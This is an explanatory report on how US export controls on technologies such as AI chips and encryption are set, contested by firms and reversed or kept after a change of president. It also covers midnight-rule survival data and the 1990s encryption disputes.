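# How firms contest technology export controls, and what becomes of controls issued late in a presidency

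## What are technology export controls, and how can they be contested or undone?

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The United States controls exports of weapons and of civilian products with military uses, including encryption software, satellites, fast computers and, since October 2022, the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The State Department licenses weapons exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most controls on civilian technology, and its rules make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

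These controls cost American firms sales, and the standing objection is that they may achieve nothing in return. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*, a report for Congress, note that where foreign suppliers offer the same technology, a control can fail to keep it from its target and also put American firms at a disadvantage. Exporters therefore often fight the rules, and a change of president gives them a new chance to do so. A late-issued rule, or midnight rule, is one that an administration publishes between a presidential election and the inauguration of a president of the other party. The new administration immediately inherits a rule it did not write and may not want. Its options depend on how BIS creates controls.

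### From classification to licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a catalogue called the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, according to the bureau's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. The first digit gives one of ten categories (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), the letter gives one of five groups (A for equipment and components, D for software, E for technology), and the last three digits indicate the type of control and identify the entry. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence.

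Every entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism. For most items, the exporter checks those reasons against a chart with a row for each country and columns for the reasons. An X where the row and column meet means that the shipment needs a licence unless a licence exception covers it. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad that is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column, which is enough to trigger the licence requirement even though it has none in the anti-terrorism column. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000 for that item, so the exporter must qualify for another exception or apply for a licence.

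The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which set the present chip thresholds, applies the licence requirement for AI chips by country group instead of using the chart. One such group, Country Group D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Officials judge licence applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for chips going to D:5 countries and Macau and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved a class of chips for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review, on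 conditions that include independent testing in the United States. Exporters still need a licence for all of these chips, so checking only whether the control remains in force would miss the change in the likely decision.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence even when the product itself is harmless. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes the usual terms as a licence requirement for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS added 143 names in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

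In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least a 50% stake. Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* reports an estimate that this Affiliates Rule reached 20,000 more companies in China alone. The Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met that October.

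The EAR also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can need a US licence because American technology was used to make it. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, breaks the rule into three tests: what the product is, what technology or equipment went into making it, and who will receive it. Most versions of the rule use all three to limit what it covers. For certain companies on the Entity List, BIS dropped the first test, so the rule can cover almost any type of product.

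US export controls can apply to foreign-made goods that are several steps removed from US technology. Seagate, a disk-drive maker, coated disks in Singapore with machines produced from controlled US technology. The finished drives were ordinary EAR99 goods, but selling them to the Chinese firm Huawei, which is on the US Entity List, still broke US export rules. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced a $36 million penalty against the German company Bosch for sending Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software without licences. Because US rules affect them too, foreign firms and their governments join the disputes over those rules.

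### Total processing performance

A control on AI chips needs a line between chips that require a licence and chips that do not. Since October 2023 BIS has drawn it mainly with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip works at several bit lengths, uses the highest value.

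For example, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists the speed of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 74 MacTOPS. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, and its TPP is the same.

The 2023 rule puts chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the upper tier of control. A lower tier begins at 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points below that threshold. BIS also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to keep makers from avoiding the controls by selling many small, dense chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is outside both tiers only if its performance density is below 3.2. The H200 has a TPP of 15,840, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

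BIS now also applies TPP to whole data centres. A November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese and certain other companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

### Why the rules come and go quickly

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act. They publish a proposed rule, take comments, generally wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect, and defend their reasons in court if someone sues. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure*, exempts what BIS does under that Act from both the rulemaking requirements and ordinary judicial review, with exceptions for matters such as civil penalties. Before amending the EAR,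 the President must still notify one committee in each chamber of Congress and give reasons for the change.

The exemption predates the 2018 Act. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, described licensing decisions under the previous export statute as final and unreviewable. Congress did say in that statute that it wanted BIS to propose its controls and hear comments before they took effect, where practicable (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). The corresponding section of the 2018 Act omits this preference, although BIS still proposes some rules in advance, notably for emerging technologies.

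BIS issues urgent controls as interim final rules, which take effect on or soon after publication and are open to comment afterwards. It released the first AI chip controls this way on 7 October 2022, received 43 comments on 78 topics, and published its answers and the revised thresholds a year later. When some commenters asked for longer notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts. Another commenter complained that the agency had abandoned a tradition of consulting first. BIS answered that, except during one period of reform, it had issued the vast majority of its rules without proposing them first.

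The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to act quickly when restricting goods that buyers can hoard. The exemption also covers loosening controls, where that risk doesn't justify haste. When BIS eased its policy on chips for China in January 2026, it cited the 2018 Act, took no comments beforehand and put the change into effect on the day of publication. An ordinary agency usually has to propose repealing a rule and then defend the repeal in court, and opponents can use each stage to slow it down. Supporters of an export control have almost no such means of delay when a new administration wants to undo it.

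A company can still argue in court that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers that Congress gave it, but it must show that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. *Out of Control* rates this as perhaps the most viable claim against the wider foreign direct product rule, but still unlikely to succeed. It also covers constitutional claims and challenges to particular penalties, and gives most of them no better chance.

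The argument may be stronger against the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to treat renting out computing power as outside the EAR and had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The bill has not become law.

### How firms respond

A firm that dislikes a control has six main courses open to it, and large firms usually take several at once.

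- Private lobbying: industry experts sit on BIS's technical advisory committees, which hold some sessions behind closed doors, and BIS worked with them on the revised chip thresholds of 2023.
- Public statements: Nvidia and its rival AMD argued that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from January 2025, could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* relates.
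- Formal comments: the Semiconductor Industry Association, in *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), complained that Washington had negotiated no market-opening trade deals while other governments pursued them aggressively.
- Lawsuits: the textile company Changji Esquel challenged its place on the Entity List, and a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing.
- Redesigned products: Nvidia cut down its existing silicon to make the H20 and two other chips that met the 2023 limits, according to Tom's Hardware.
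- Appeals to Congress: a member of Congress wrote to BIS that the October 2022 rule was overly broad, after hearing so from a constituent.

Redesigning a product to fall outside the control is the only one of the six methods that doesn't require persuading anybody. But the government can tighten the control in response, and in 2025 it also blocked Nvidia's redesigned chip, the H20, for a time. Under an interim final rule, firms submit comments when the control is already law or about to be, so comments are mostly useful for winning amendments.

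### How a government undoes a rule

An incoming administration can choose from a range of methods, from a memorandum on the first day to an Act of Congress.

| Method | What it takes | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory freeze | A presidential memorandum telling agencies to hold unpublished rules and consider postponing those not yet in effect | Very easy, but it does not by itself stop a rule already in effect |
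| Delayed effective date | A short notice or rule that moves a deadline | Easy for BIS, and repeatable |
| Non-enforcement | An instruction to enforcement staff | Very easy, but the rule stays on the books |
| Rescinding rule | A new rule that deletes the old text | Moderate: BIS needs no prior comments, but departments must agree |
| Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) | Simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, within a limited period | Hard, and it bars a substantially similar rule afterwards |
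| Statute | A bill through both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature | Hardest, and the most durable |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely delays its controls. In April 2026 it pushed back a deadline in its chip controls four days before it fell due (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026). It has also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, according to a summary of the notice on the regulation tracker PolicyRisk. With a suspension like this, the rule's supporters can still hope to see it in force, and the government has something to bargain with in the meantime.

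Non-enforcement can last a long time. In May 2025 the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule was already in effect, but most of its requirements did not bind exporters until 15 May, just after the instruction. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in the rule on remote access that the National Law Review (2026) summarises. For eighteen months the text remained in the regulations, and the government could have decided to enforce it. BIS could have rescinded the rule without seeking public comment, so legal procedure had little to do with the delay. Officials disagreed over what should come next, and WilmerHale reads BIS's unusual announcement, which attributed the new rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, as a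 sign of a split inside the government.

Congress can pass a law that abolishes a control or stops the next president from undoing it. Members often attach export provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law that Congress reliably passes. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the NDAA in August 2018.

### Four outcomes

A control can have four outcomes after a change of president. It is *reversed* if the government cancels it or never enforces it. It is *diluted* if it stays in force with weaker terms, exemptions or generous licensing. It is *replaced* if the government cancels it but pursues the same aim through a different rule. It is *entrenched* if a later administration keeps or extends it, or Congress writes it into statute.

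Suppose an outgoing administration publishes a rule ten days before the inauguration. From mid-May, exporters will need a licence to send any chip with a TPP above 5,000 to any of thirty countries, with a presumption of denial. The rule is meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. If the new president tells BIS in April not to enforce it, and nothing replaces it, the rule is reversed. If BIS lets it take effect but switches to case-by-case review and approves nearly every application, the rule is diluted, even though all thirty countries remain on the list. If BIS rescinds it and then requires licences for large foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, the rule is replaced, because the new requirement serves the same aim. If BIS keeps the rule and adds ten countries, or Congress copies the list of thirty into the NDAA, the rule is entrenched.

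The label that fits a rule can depend on when one applies it. In the third case, a year or more might pass between the end of the old rule and the start of the new one, and during that time the old rule would look reversed. Telling dilution from survival requires licensing figures as well as the text of the rule. Those figures are hard to get; BIS told commenters in 2023 that the law requires it to withhold much of its licensing information, with limited exceptions for congressional committees.

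## Do rules issued at the end of a presidency usually survive?

Most rules issued at the end of a presidency probably survive. Agencies publish hundreds of rules between an election and an inauguration. Most are routine, and an ordinary agency must repeal a rule through the same slow procedure that produced it. New administrations concentrate on the few rules they care about, and since 2017 they have attacked those more aggressively. Nearly all the research covers agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose procedures do not bind BIS, so only part of it applies to export controls.

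### How large is the late surge?

O'Connell (2007) studied rulemaking from 1983 to 2003 using the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly report in which agencies list their current and planned rules. Agencies finished more rules in the final quarter of each administration. Ballotpedia's *Midnight rulemaking* gives counts from O'Connell's 2011 follow-up study. Cabinet departments completed 83 important actions in Bill Clinton's last quarter, against 55 in the next busiest quarter of his presidency, and 95 in George W. Bush's last quarter, against 72 in the next busiest.

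The size of the surge depends heavily on what is counted. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*, a report from Congress's audit office, found that the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations issued about 2.5 times as many regulations in their last 120 days as was usual in years without a transition. *Midnight Rules* (2012), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, found that the number of pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, rises by an average of only 17% in the three months after a presidential election. Page counts are a crude measure, because one long rule can fill more pages than twenty short ones. Page counts also vary a great deal between presidents. In Jimmy Carter's last three months, the daily count was more than 40% higher than in the same months of the three previous years, according to Roll Call's *Obama Inches Closer to Midnight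 Rules* (2012).

The late surge in rule reviews has grown relative to the normal pace mainly because the normal pace has slowed. According to American Action Forum's *An Update on Trump Midnight Regulations as the Biden Day Breaks*, the White House reviewed between 1.6 and 1.9 rules per day in the late period under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Trump. The rate for the rest of the presidency fell from 1.6 under Clinton to 0.5 under Trump. Late reviews therefore ran about a fifth above the normal pace in 2000–01 and at almost four times the normal pace in 2020–21.

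Monthly figures for significant rules show the same jump. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz 2025) counts the reviews completed by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that must clear most agencies' significant rules before publication. Revesz ran OIRA from January 2023 to January 2025. The office completed 71 reviews of final rules in December 2016, up from 15 in December 2015, and 61 in December 2020, up from 17 in December 2019.

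Observers disagree about why administrations issue so many rules late in a presidency. ACUS concluded that most late rules had been under consideration long before the election, and that agencies were mostly finishing old work or meeting deadlines set by courts and Congress. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that is critical of late rules, attributes the surge mainly to outgoing administrations that want to extend their influence. A 2014 study by the law professor Jed Stiglitz, summarised by Ballotpedia, provides some evidence of strategy. It found that presidents in their last term issued considerably more controversial rules after the election than continuing presidents did, counting a rule as controversial if it was large and drew many negative comments. Independent agencies, which presidents control less closely, showed no such pattern. The two explanations are compatible if most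 late rules are unfinished work and a minority are strategic.

### Are late rules rushed?

Review times do not show that late rules are rushed, a flaw that ought to make them easier to attack in court and in public. The Congressional Research Service's *Midnight Rulemaking* describes the worry that a flood of rules could overwhelm the officials who review them. But Public Citizen's *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016) found that OIRA spent an average of 47 days on the rules with large economic effects that it cleared in the transitions of 2000 and 2008, compared with 48 days outside transitions from 1999 to 2015. In 2000, late rules got longer reviews than those from earlier in the year, at 50 days against 39.

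Public participation does not decline for late rules either. Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, in *In the Midnight Hour*, examined 962 rules that OIRA reviewed around the four times the presidency changed party between 2000 and 2021. They used Federal Register documents to record how many days the public had to comment on each rule, whether the agency extended the comment period, and whether it held a public hearing or meeting. They had expected late rules to do worse on all three measures.

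Late rules had comment periods averaging 85 days, against 79 for other rules, a difference that could easily be chance. Agencies extended the comment period for 25% of the late rules and 16% of the others, and held hearings or meetings for 18% of each. The process was most open for a small group of rules that agencies had proposed in the first years of a presidency and finished only after the election. Their comment periods averaged 139 days, against 78 for all other rules, and 43% of them got an extension. Balla and colleagues also found no significant shortfall for rules that agencies proposed after 1 June of an election year and either finished just outside the late period or never finished.

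These results cover only the chance to comment, so they don't show whether agencies paid attention to the comments. Other studies that Balla and colleagues cite found that the economic analysis behind late rules is weaker than usual. A long consultation also doesn't guarantee that a rule will survive. Early in Trump's first term, the EPA proposed a rule to limit its use of research whose underlying data are not public. It extended the comment period, held a hearing, and took comments again on a revised proposal. It finished the rule in January 2021, and a federal court later struck it down.

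### How many late rules survive?

The obvious way to test whether late rules survive is to follow them and other rules for several years and compare how many of each the government repeals or amends, but this is difficult to do. *Midnight Rules* (Beermann 2012), a report commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), considered both the durability and the volume of late rules. According to ACUS's *Committee on Rulemaking Minutes* (2012), Beermann explained that the study he had planned was too ambitious to complete. Court decisions were particularly hard to use because courts and agencies identify rules differently. Beermann also interviewed current and former officials, most of whom had noticed no significant difference in quality between late rules and others.

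Even a complete count of surviving rules would be a poor guide to their quality. Whatever its merits, a rule can fall because the new president campaigned against it, or last because nobody thinks repeal is worth the trouble. Routine rules survive almost automatically, so a president who issues many of them will have a high survival rate even if few of the important ones last. Survival is still the right measure here because this section is about what happens to late rules, not whether they are good.

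The number of rules that new administrations suspend in their first months gives a rough upper limit on how many late rules are lost early. In *The Frequency of Regulatory Suspensions in the 21st Century*, Febrizio and Liu (2021) searched every final rule that agencies published between 20 January and 30 April of a new president's first year for those that delayed another rule's effective or compliance date. They checked samples by hand and found an accuracy above 95%. They then compared the number of suspensions with the number of final rules that the previous administration published between the election and the inauguration. The last column below adds Ballotpedia's count of late rules that Congress cancelled under the Congressional Review Act (CRA).

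| Change of president | Late rules | Suspensions by 30 April | Suspensions per 100 late rules | CRA disapprovals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton to George W. Bush, 2001 | 954 | 87 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Bush to Obama, 2009 | 861 | 27 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Obama to Trump, 2017 | 841 | 107 | 12.7 | 14 |
| Trump to Biden, 2021 | 767 | 43 | 5.6 | 3 |

There were 282 suspensions and disapprovals across the four transitions, compared with 3,423 late rules. Some of the suspended rules dated from before the election, and some suspensions expired, so these two methods removed at most about 8% of late rules overall and 14% in 2017, the harshest transition. The losses over a full presidential term must be higher, because the count stops in April and leaves out court defeats, ordinary repeals and amendments that weaken a rule. Febrizio and Liu did not track which suspended rules eventually took effect.

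The Republican presidents suspended more rules than the Democrats did, even after allowing for the number of late rules they inherited. A few agencies account for much of the difference. The EPA has had more suspensions than any other agency, and a single action in 2017 delayed 30 of its rules. The Energy Department had 21 suspensions for 52 late rules, while the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had 10 for 337.

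A late final rule is also much safer than a late proposal. Beermann told the committee that agencies publish more proposals than usual after an election and that new administrations abandon many of them. Carol Ann Siciliano, an EPA official on the same committee, said that the last rules an administration publishes are the most likely to be reviewed and the easiest for its successor to undo. But the Mercatus Center calls late rulemaking a very effective strategy, because repeal can be so costly. Both can be right, since a rule issued in December is more vulnerable than one issued the previous spring, but an outgoing president who leaves only a proposal will usually end up with no rule.

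### How Congress cancels a late rule

The CRA lets a new Congress cancel rules from the end of the old one. Revesz describes a process in four steps.

1. The agency publishes the rule and submits it to both chambers. The submission counts only from the date on which the Congressional Record shows that the Senate has referred the rule to a committee, and a long recess can delay that by weeks.
2. Once the session of Congress is over, officials count back sixty legislative days, roughly the days on which a chamber meets. The two chambers can arrive at different dates, in which case the earlier one applies. In 2024 the House count went back to 16 August and the Senate count to 20 August, so the look-back period began on 16 August.
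3. The next Congress can pass a resolution disapproving any rule from that period. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs a simple majority instead of the usual sixty votes.
4. If the president signs it, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect. The agency cannot issue a rule that is substantially the same unless Congress authorises one.

The last step normally requires a change of party in the White House, since few presidents would sign a measure overturning their own administration's rules. The new president's party also needs to control both chambers of Congress. This is common, and no president since George H. W. Bush in 1989 has taken office with the opposite party controlling both.

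Before 2017, Congress had used the Congressional Review Act successfully only once, to overturn a workplace ergonomics rule in 2001. Trump then signed 14 disapproval resolutions in four months and had signed 16 by May 2018. Biden signed three in June 2021. Each resolution covers one rule and takes up floor time, which limits how many Congress can pass. The Midnight Rules Relief Act would let members cancel several rules with a single vote. According to Ballotpedia, the House passed it by 210 to 201 in December 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before the session ended, and its sponsor reintroduced it the following month.

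The Biden administration responded to the experience of 2017 by finishing its rules early, with a target of the end of April 2024. OIRA completed 52% of its final-year reviews between January and April, compared with 19% under Trump in 2020, 17% under Obama in 2016 and 22% under Bush in 2008. It cleared 81 rules in April and four in May.

After clearance, a rule must still be published and properly submitted to Congress before it is safe from the CRA. All 81 of Biden's April rules were in the Federal Register by 20 May and properly before Congress by 2 August. The Trump and Obama administrations did not complete both steps for their own April rules until 25 August and 6 September, respectively. At their pace, some of Biden's rules would have fallen into the look-back period.

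Nobody could know in advance when the period would start, because it is counted backwards from the end of the session. Each extra day Congress meets in December moves the start later, and each cancelled day moves it earlier. On 21 August 2024 the Congressional Research Service was still estimating a start of 1 August. A government shutdown could have stopped work on the rules and moved the date earlier still.

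Because the CRA could not be used to overturn these rules, the contest over them was slower and more public. On 12 March 2025 the EPA announced that it would seek to repeal the core of its Biden-era rules, which meant going through the full procedure for each one. Revesz is not a neutral judge of this strategy, since he directed it, but the dates come from public records, and opponents of Biden's rules agreed that they were finished too early for the CRA to apply.

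### Delays, paused lawsuits and withdrawals

Every president since Ronald Reagan who took over from the other party has begun by freezing unfinished rules. Administrations since 2017 have gone further, according to 2019 and 2022 articles by the legal scholars Bethany Davis Noll and Richard Revesz. These administrations have made heavy use of the Congressional Review Act (CRA), asked courts to pause lawsuits against their predecessors' rules, and suspended such rules. The first Trump administration suspended some rules that were already in effect, and suspended others indefinitely.

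Delay matters because a rule is harder to remove once it is in operation. The clearest example is the energy efficiency law, which forbids the Energy Department to weaken a standard already in force. An administration that wants a looser standard must therefore stop the new one before its effective date. This probably explains why the Energy Department had so many suspensions for so few late rules, and why a third of the rules that the Trump administration postponed twice were efficiency standards. Business investment can have a similar effect. Revesz points out that companies make lasting investments to meet an approaching compliance deadline, so the rule achieves part of its purpose even if it is later removed.

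Pausing a lawsuit also helps a new administration because a ruling that upheld the old rule would make a repeal harder to justify. The administration therefore asks the court to hold the case while it reconsiders the rule. In early 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington granted such requests in the cases over Biden's limits on power plants' greenhouse gases and hazardous air pollutants, and over the national standard for fine particles. The April push had come too late to prevent this. Opponents often have sixty days to sue, and that court typically takes about a year to decide, so Revesz concludes that a president who wants the courts to settle a rule must finish it in the third year of the term.

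A new administration's simplest option is to withdraw a rule before it is printed, but the same court narrowed that option in 2022. The Office of the Federal Register makes each rule available for public inspection shortly before printing it. In *Humane Society v. USDA*, the court held that once a final rule is available for inspection, an agency cannot withdraw it without notice and comment, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Court Decision Extends the Period for Issuing Midnight Rules* (2022) explains. This gives the outgoing administration the extra time between inspection and printing. In a 2025 case about a Labor Department rule, the court said that a rule becomes valid for the public when the office finishes processing it and makes it available for inspection.

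The practical effect is small. The office already refused such late withdrawals except in unusual circumstances, and the Administrative Conference had urged it to keep doing so. A count by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) found that new presidents had withdrawn relatively few rules at this stage, though some in each transition were important. Trump withdrew more than Biden did.

### Which findings apply to export controls?

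The surge in rules at the end of a presidency should also occur at BIS, because its officials face the same deadline as the rest of the outgoing administration. An ordinary agency can finish a major rule in January only if it proposed the rule long before. BIS can issue a rule without proposing it first, so its late rules are more likely to contain new policy.

The high survival rate of ordinary rules is a poor guide to whether a late export control will last, because that rate depends largely on how difficult rules are to repeal, and BIS is exempt from the procedures that create most of the difficulty. The Commerce Department's low rate of suspensions does not settle the question, because the department also issues rules on fisheries and other subjects unrelated to export control. A late control is protected mainly by political inertia, since new officials have limited time and several departments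 must agree on a change.

The CRA matters less for export controls than for environmental rules, because a president who dislikes a control can have BIS delete it without using Senate time. The Act would add only a ban on substantially similar rules, which is a drawback for an administration that objects to its predecessor's method but still wants to keep advanced chips from China. The ban would suit a Congress that wanted to stop later presidents from issuing similar controls. Finishing a BIS rule by April would give it little legal protection, since a new administration can rescind it whatever its date.

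Paused lawsuits matter little for BIS controls, because so few suits against BIS can succeed. *Humane Society* probably matters little too. It requires an agency to use notice and comment to cancel a posted rule, but BIS can cancel one with another rule that needs neither. The findings on public participation do not apply to BIS controls, because Balla and colleagues measured the opportunity to comment before a rule was final, and companies usually first see a BIS control when it is already law.

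The point about investment does apply, so the effective date matters. Exporters that have already changed their products, contracts and customer checks have less to gain from repeal than those still waiting for a deadline. The Administrative Conference advises outgoing administrations to choose an effective date at least 90 days into the new term, so that new officials have time to review the rule. An administration that wants its control to last has reason to set an earlier date. The AI Diffusion Rule's main deadline, 15 May 2025, fell 115 days after the inauguration.

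## How did firms fight controls on encryption, computers and satellites?

American firms fought three long disputes over export controls in the 1990s, about encryption software, fast computers and commercial satellites. Each time they relied mainly on the usual objection that foreign customers could buy the product elsewhere. The software makers won in 2000, the computer makers repeatedly won higher limits, and the satellite makers did not win until 2013. The disputes differed partly in how much freedom the law gave the president. He could relax the encryption rules on his own, had to justify each change in the computer limits to Congress, and after 1998 could not relax the satellite controls without a new statute.

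### Encryption and the spare key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Breaking a 56-bit key by trial and error therefore takes 65,536 (2^16) times as long as breaking a 40-bit key.

For decades the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that this suited commerce badly because each sale needed its own licence, which could take months to get and had to name the final customer. Software companies that sold through dealers often did not know who that customer was. Under the law on military exports, it also made no difference whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country. Diffie and Landau both worked for the computer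 maker Sun Microsystems, so they write from the industry's side.

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the Commerce Department and the software firm RSA Data Security on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. In January 1997 a key of that length was broken in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history of the dispute written for Congress in 2001.

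The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build one version for export and a stronger one for home. The Clinton administration doubted that Congress would pass limits on domestic encryption, so it used export rules to influence what Americans could buy.

The Clinton administration wanted police and intelligence agencies to be able to obtain a spare key to encrypted communications when they had legal authority. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of the key. The administration put the chip into new government equipment and hoped that companies would adopt it too. Companies objected strongly, mainly to government agencies holding the keys, and few customers wanted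 the chip. In 1994 the administration proposed that private "trusted third parties" hold the keys instead. In 1996 it changed the name of the idea from "key escrow" to "key recovery", partly because the old name had a bad reputation. Opponents called these plans Clipper II and Clipper III.

### The bargain of December 1996

On 30 December 1996 the government moved commercial encryption out of the munitions regime. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed everything except products designed for military use from its list. The same day, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set new terms at the Commerce Department. (BIS used the name Bureau of Export Administration until 2002.)

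Under the new terms, which would last two years, a manufacturer could export 56-bit products without key recovery if it submitted a plan to develop and market products that had it. Each permission lasted six months, and the bureau renewed it only if the firm was meeting the milestones in its plan. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

Transferring encryption controls to the Commerce Department should have given exporters a better argument, because the law on civilian exports took account of foreign supply. President Clinton ruled out that argument in the order behind the rule. He determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not review the facts about foreign supply without exposing classified information.

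The new rule rested on the president's emergency powers because the export statute had expired in 1994, as GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997) notes. Congress had no part in the rule, which, like most of the bureau's rules, took effect without first being proposed.

### How the software industry responded

At first the industry was divided. Some companies developed key recovery products to satisfy the policy, and in 1996 a group of them formed the Key Recovery Alliance to make such products marketable. Software vendors told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, that they had good reason not to criticise the policy openly because the officials who ran the controls had so much power over them.

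In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy to lobby against export controls on encryption and against compulsory key recovery. Its members included Microsoft and America Online, but also the National Rifle Association and a law enforcement group. This mix made it harder for the administration to present the dispute as one between business and public safety.

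The industry also got unexpected support from a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested from the National Research Council. The council appointed sixteen experts, thirteen of whom received security clearances. Because so many of them had served in government, opponents expected the panel to support the controls. But in its May 1996 report, the panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended loosening the controls gradually and making 56-bit products easy to export.

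The evidence on foreign competition was mixed. A 1997 survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 foreign products, at least 167 of them strong. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The product counts are better evidence than that forecast, whose upper figure is almost three times the lower one, but they do not show how many customers switched suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the controls replied that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised.

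Network Associates showed how easily encryption technology could leave the country. It owned Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program with 128-bit keys that it could not export. The rules covered source code, the human-readable text of a program, on a disk or on the internet, but not in a printed book. In March 1998 Network Associates announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from the specifications in a book by PGP's creator, Philip Zimmermann. A Dutch firm then sold that version under the PGP name. Network Associates believed it had broken no law because it had given the Swiss company no technical help.

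In September 1998 the government ended its two-year bargain early and announced that firms could export 56-bit products without any promise about key recovery. By then this helped firms little, because customers had come to expect 128 bits. Two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had spent less than $250,000 to show that 56-bit keys could be broken.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

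Companies left the main court challenge to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley. Bernstein had noticed that the rules controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of fixed size. He wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long, to show that anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, the academic paper about it or even instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech.

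The government kept changing its encryption rules while Bernstein challenged them in court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a federal judge ruled in April 1996 that source code counts as speech and in December that the State Department's rules were unconstitutional. By then, control over encryption was passing to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. He won again in August 1997, but the courts put the order on hold during the appeal.

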